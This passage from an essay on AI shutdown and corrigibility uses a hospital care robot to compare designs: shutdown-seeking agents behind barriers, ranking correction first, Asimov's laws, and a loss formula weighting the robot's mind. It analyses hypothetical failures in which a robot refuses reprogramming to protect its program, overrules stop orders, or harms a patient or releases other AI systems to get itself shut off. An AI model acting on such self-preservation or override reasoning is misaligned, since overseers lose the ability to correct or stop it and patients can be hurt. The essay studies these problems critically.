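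But ordinary maintenance can look like an effort to extend a run. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot has no reason to stop working and recharge, because for a run of any given length, it would have made more deliveries by skipping the charge. Designers could avoid this by counting a run as over only when a person ends it. A robot with a flat battery would then still be in its run, getting nothing done, and recharging would improve its results at most run lengths. Designers would have to treat repairs the same way.

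### Agents that want people to switch them off

Another idea is to make shutdown the agent's main goal. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have argued for shutdown-seeking agents, and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) works through how this might be done. The agent could have useful work as a second goal for when it can't reach its off switch, or people could promise to switch it off once it has done a reasonable job.

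Conitzer's version puts the agent inside two barriers, a weak inner one with a shutdown button just beyond it and an outer one as strong as people can make it. Any ability that would worry people should also let the agent reach the button easily. For example, the designers could set up a public website that switches the agent off when anyone visits it. An agent that gained free access to the internet, or learned to manipulate people into visiting pages for it, would use that ability to shut itself down.

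For this to keep people safe, he says, every dangerous level of ability must have a lower level that is enough to reach the button. People must test an agent between those two levels before building anything stronger. That agent must press the button at once, and people must then stop. He calls these assumptions rather strong, and the last may be the hardest to meet, because after a shutdown a company might just strengthen the inner barrier and try again.

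An agent could also pursue shutdown in harmful ways, such as releasing other AI systems first to make sure it stays off. If staff switch off any robot that hurts a patient, a shutdown-seeking robot could quickly get itself switched off by hurting one.

Conitzer suggests that a capable agent does no harm if it shuts itself down without doing its work. This may be true of a system that answers questions, but not of a robot holding up a patient. Such a robot would accept the order from the ward desk in all three versions of the case, and might switch itself off with no order at all. Conitzer recognises a larger form of this problem, in which people depend on a system for years before it finds a way to reach its shutdown button. To make such a late shutdown less likely, he suggests using puzzles that an agent either solves straight away or never solves.

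### Putting correction first

Designers could instead make corrigibility the robot's only goal. It would then look after patients because the staff wanted it to, and it would have no separate reason to overrule them for a patient's sake. But it would depend entirely on the staff for direction, so if a visitor collapsed in an empty corridor and nobody had given instructions about visitors, the robot might roll past without helping.

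Ranking corrigibility first and patients second avoids this, but a strict ranking can have absurd results. Suppose the robot is holding the patient when it notices a loose wire on its off switch, and fixing the wire would make the switch 0.1% more reliable. Under a strict ranking, any gain in people's control outweighs any harm to patients, so the robot lets her fall and fixes the wire. A better rule would require the robot to obey orders to stop and never to weaken people's control, but would treat repairs to the switch as one job among others.

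A corrigible robot also mustn't deceive people, so it should tell the person at the desk what it knows. It could report that it is holding a patient, wait five seconds for a reply, and then stop safely unless the person cancels the stop. Someone who hadn't known about the patient would cancel, while a nurse who had seen the patient struggling to breathe would confirm. The robot therefore doesn't have to decide which is true when it can't tell. The five-second limit has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise a confident robot could keep asking until someone cancelled.

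This rule will sometimes hurt a patient whom a disobedient robot would have saved, for instance when nobody at the desk reads the message. On the earlier figures, the robot is the danger in about 68 of every 100 such orders, so obeying immediately harms about 32 patients and refusing harms about 68. Letting the robot judge each case would harm fewer than 32 only if its judgement stayed reliable when its sensors had failed, which is when people most need to stop it.

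### How much self-protection a machine needs

Even a robot with no survival drive has to stay off the stairs and keep its battery charged. *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* starts from the example of the author's vacuum cleaner, which returns to its charger without any sign of panic. The author, Fisher, thinks machines need some self-protection for economic reasons, since a robot with no reflexes would keep breaking and wouldn't go for repairs. But he sees little reason for a machine to fear death if people can back it up and restart it.

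Under the Third Law of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, a robot must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the First Law, about protecting people, or the Second, about obeying them. Self-protection therefore never justifies refusing an order. But the care robot would be refusing for the patient's sake, and the First Law outranks the Second. If the robot believed the patient would fall, it would have to disobey, whether or not its belief was correct.

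Swapping the first two laws would fix this, but then people could order a robot to attack someone. A hospital could instead rank only orders to stop above protecting patients, and let the robot refuse orders to do harm.

Fisher doubts that anyone could make such laws hold in practice, because a software error might disable the conditions on the Third Law, or a machine might reason its way around them. He prefers to add up losses. The robot should avoid actions that make this total worse:

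κ₁ × harm to people's health + κ₂ × harm to people's well-being + κ₃ × harm to the robot's mind

The κs are weights. Fisher gives the mind a large weight and the body only a modest one, so a robot with a backup should readily sacrifice its body for a person.

This would work well for falls and collisions, but less well for correction. Suppose an engineer wants to replace part of the robot's program to prevent 50 units of harm to patients. If the robot counts the change as 200 units of damage to its mind, then under the formula it should refuse. The formula doesn't require obedience, because Fisher considered the Second Law unfair to machines and deliberately left it out. In effect, the high value placed on the robot's mind gives it a drive to preserve its program.

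A simpler approach is to value the hardware at its replacement cost and give the robot's survival no value beyond that. Suppose a new robot would cost the hospital 20 units. A 0.1 risk of falling down the stairs counts as an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. If asking a nurse for help takes time worth 1 unit, the robot asks first. When she orders it to stop, nothing breaks, so the loss is zero and the robot has no reason to refuse. A robot that also valued the 1,000 deliveries it still expected to make, at 1 unit each, would count the same risk as a further expected loss of 100 and a permanent stop as a loss of 1,000.

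The replacement cost also stays the same however much the robot expects to achieve, so a more capable robot doesn't become more protective of itself just because it expects to achieve more. An animal's caution, by contrast, depends on its whole expected future. For the design to work, the penalty must apply only to accidental damage. If the hospital decides to scrap the robot, the hospital has already accepted the loss, and the robot shouldn't count it again.

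Sometimes obeying will put the hardware at risk, for instance if a nurse cuts the power while the robot is on the stairs. The robot could then lose at most 20, so the designers know that any weight above 20 is enough for obedience. With a survival drive, the possible loss would have no such natural limit.

Replacement cost is a poor guide for very expensive machines. If a prototype were worth 5,000 units, a 0.1 risk of damage would count as a loss of 500, and the prototype would let a patient suffer 100 units of harm to avoid that risk. The designers would have to set the hardware's maximum value well below the harm of an injury, even if this meant losing the prototype.
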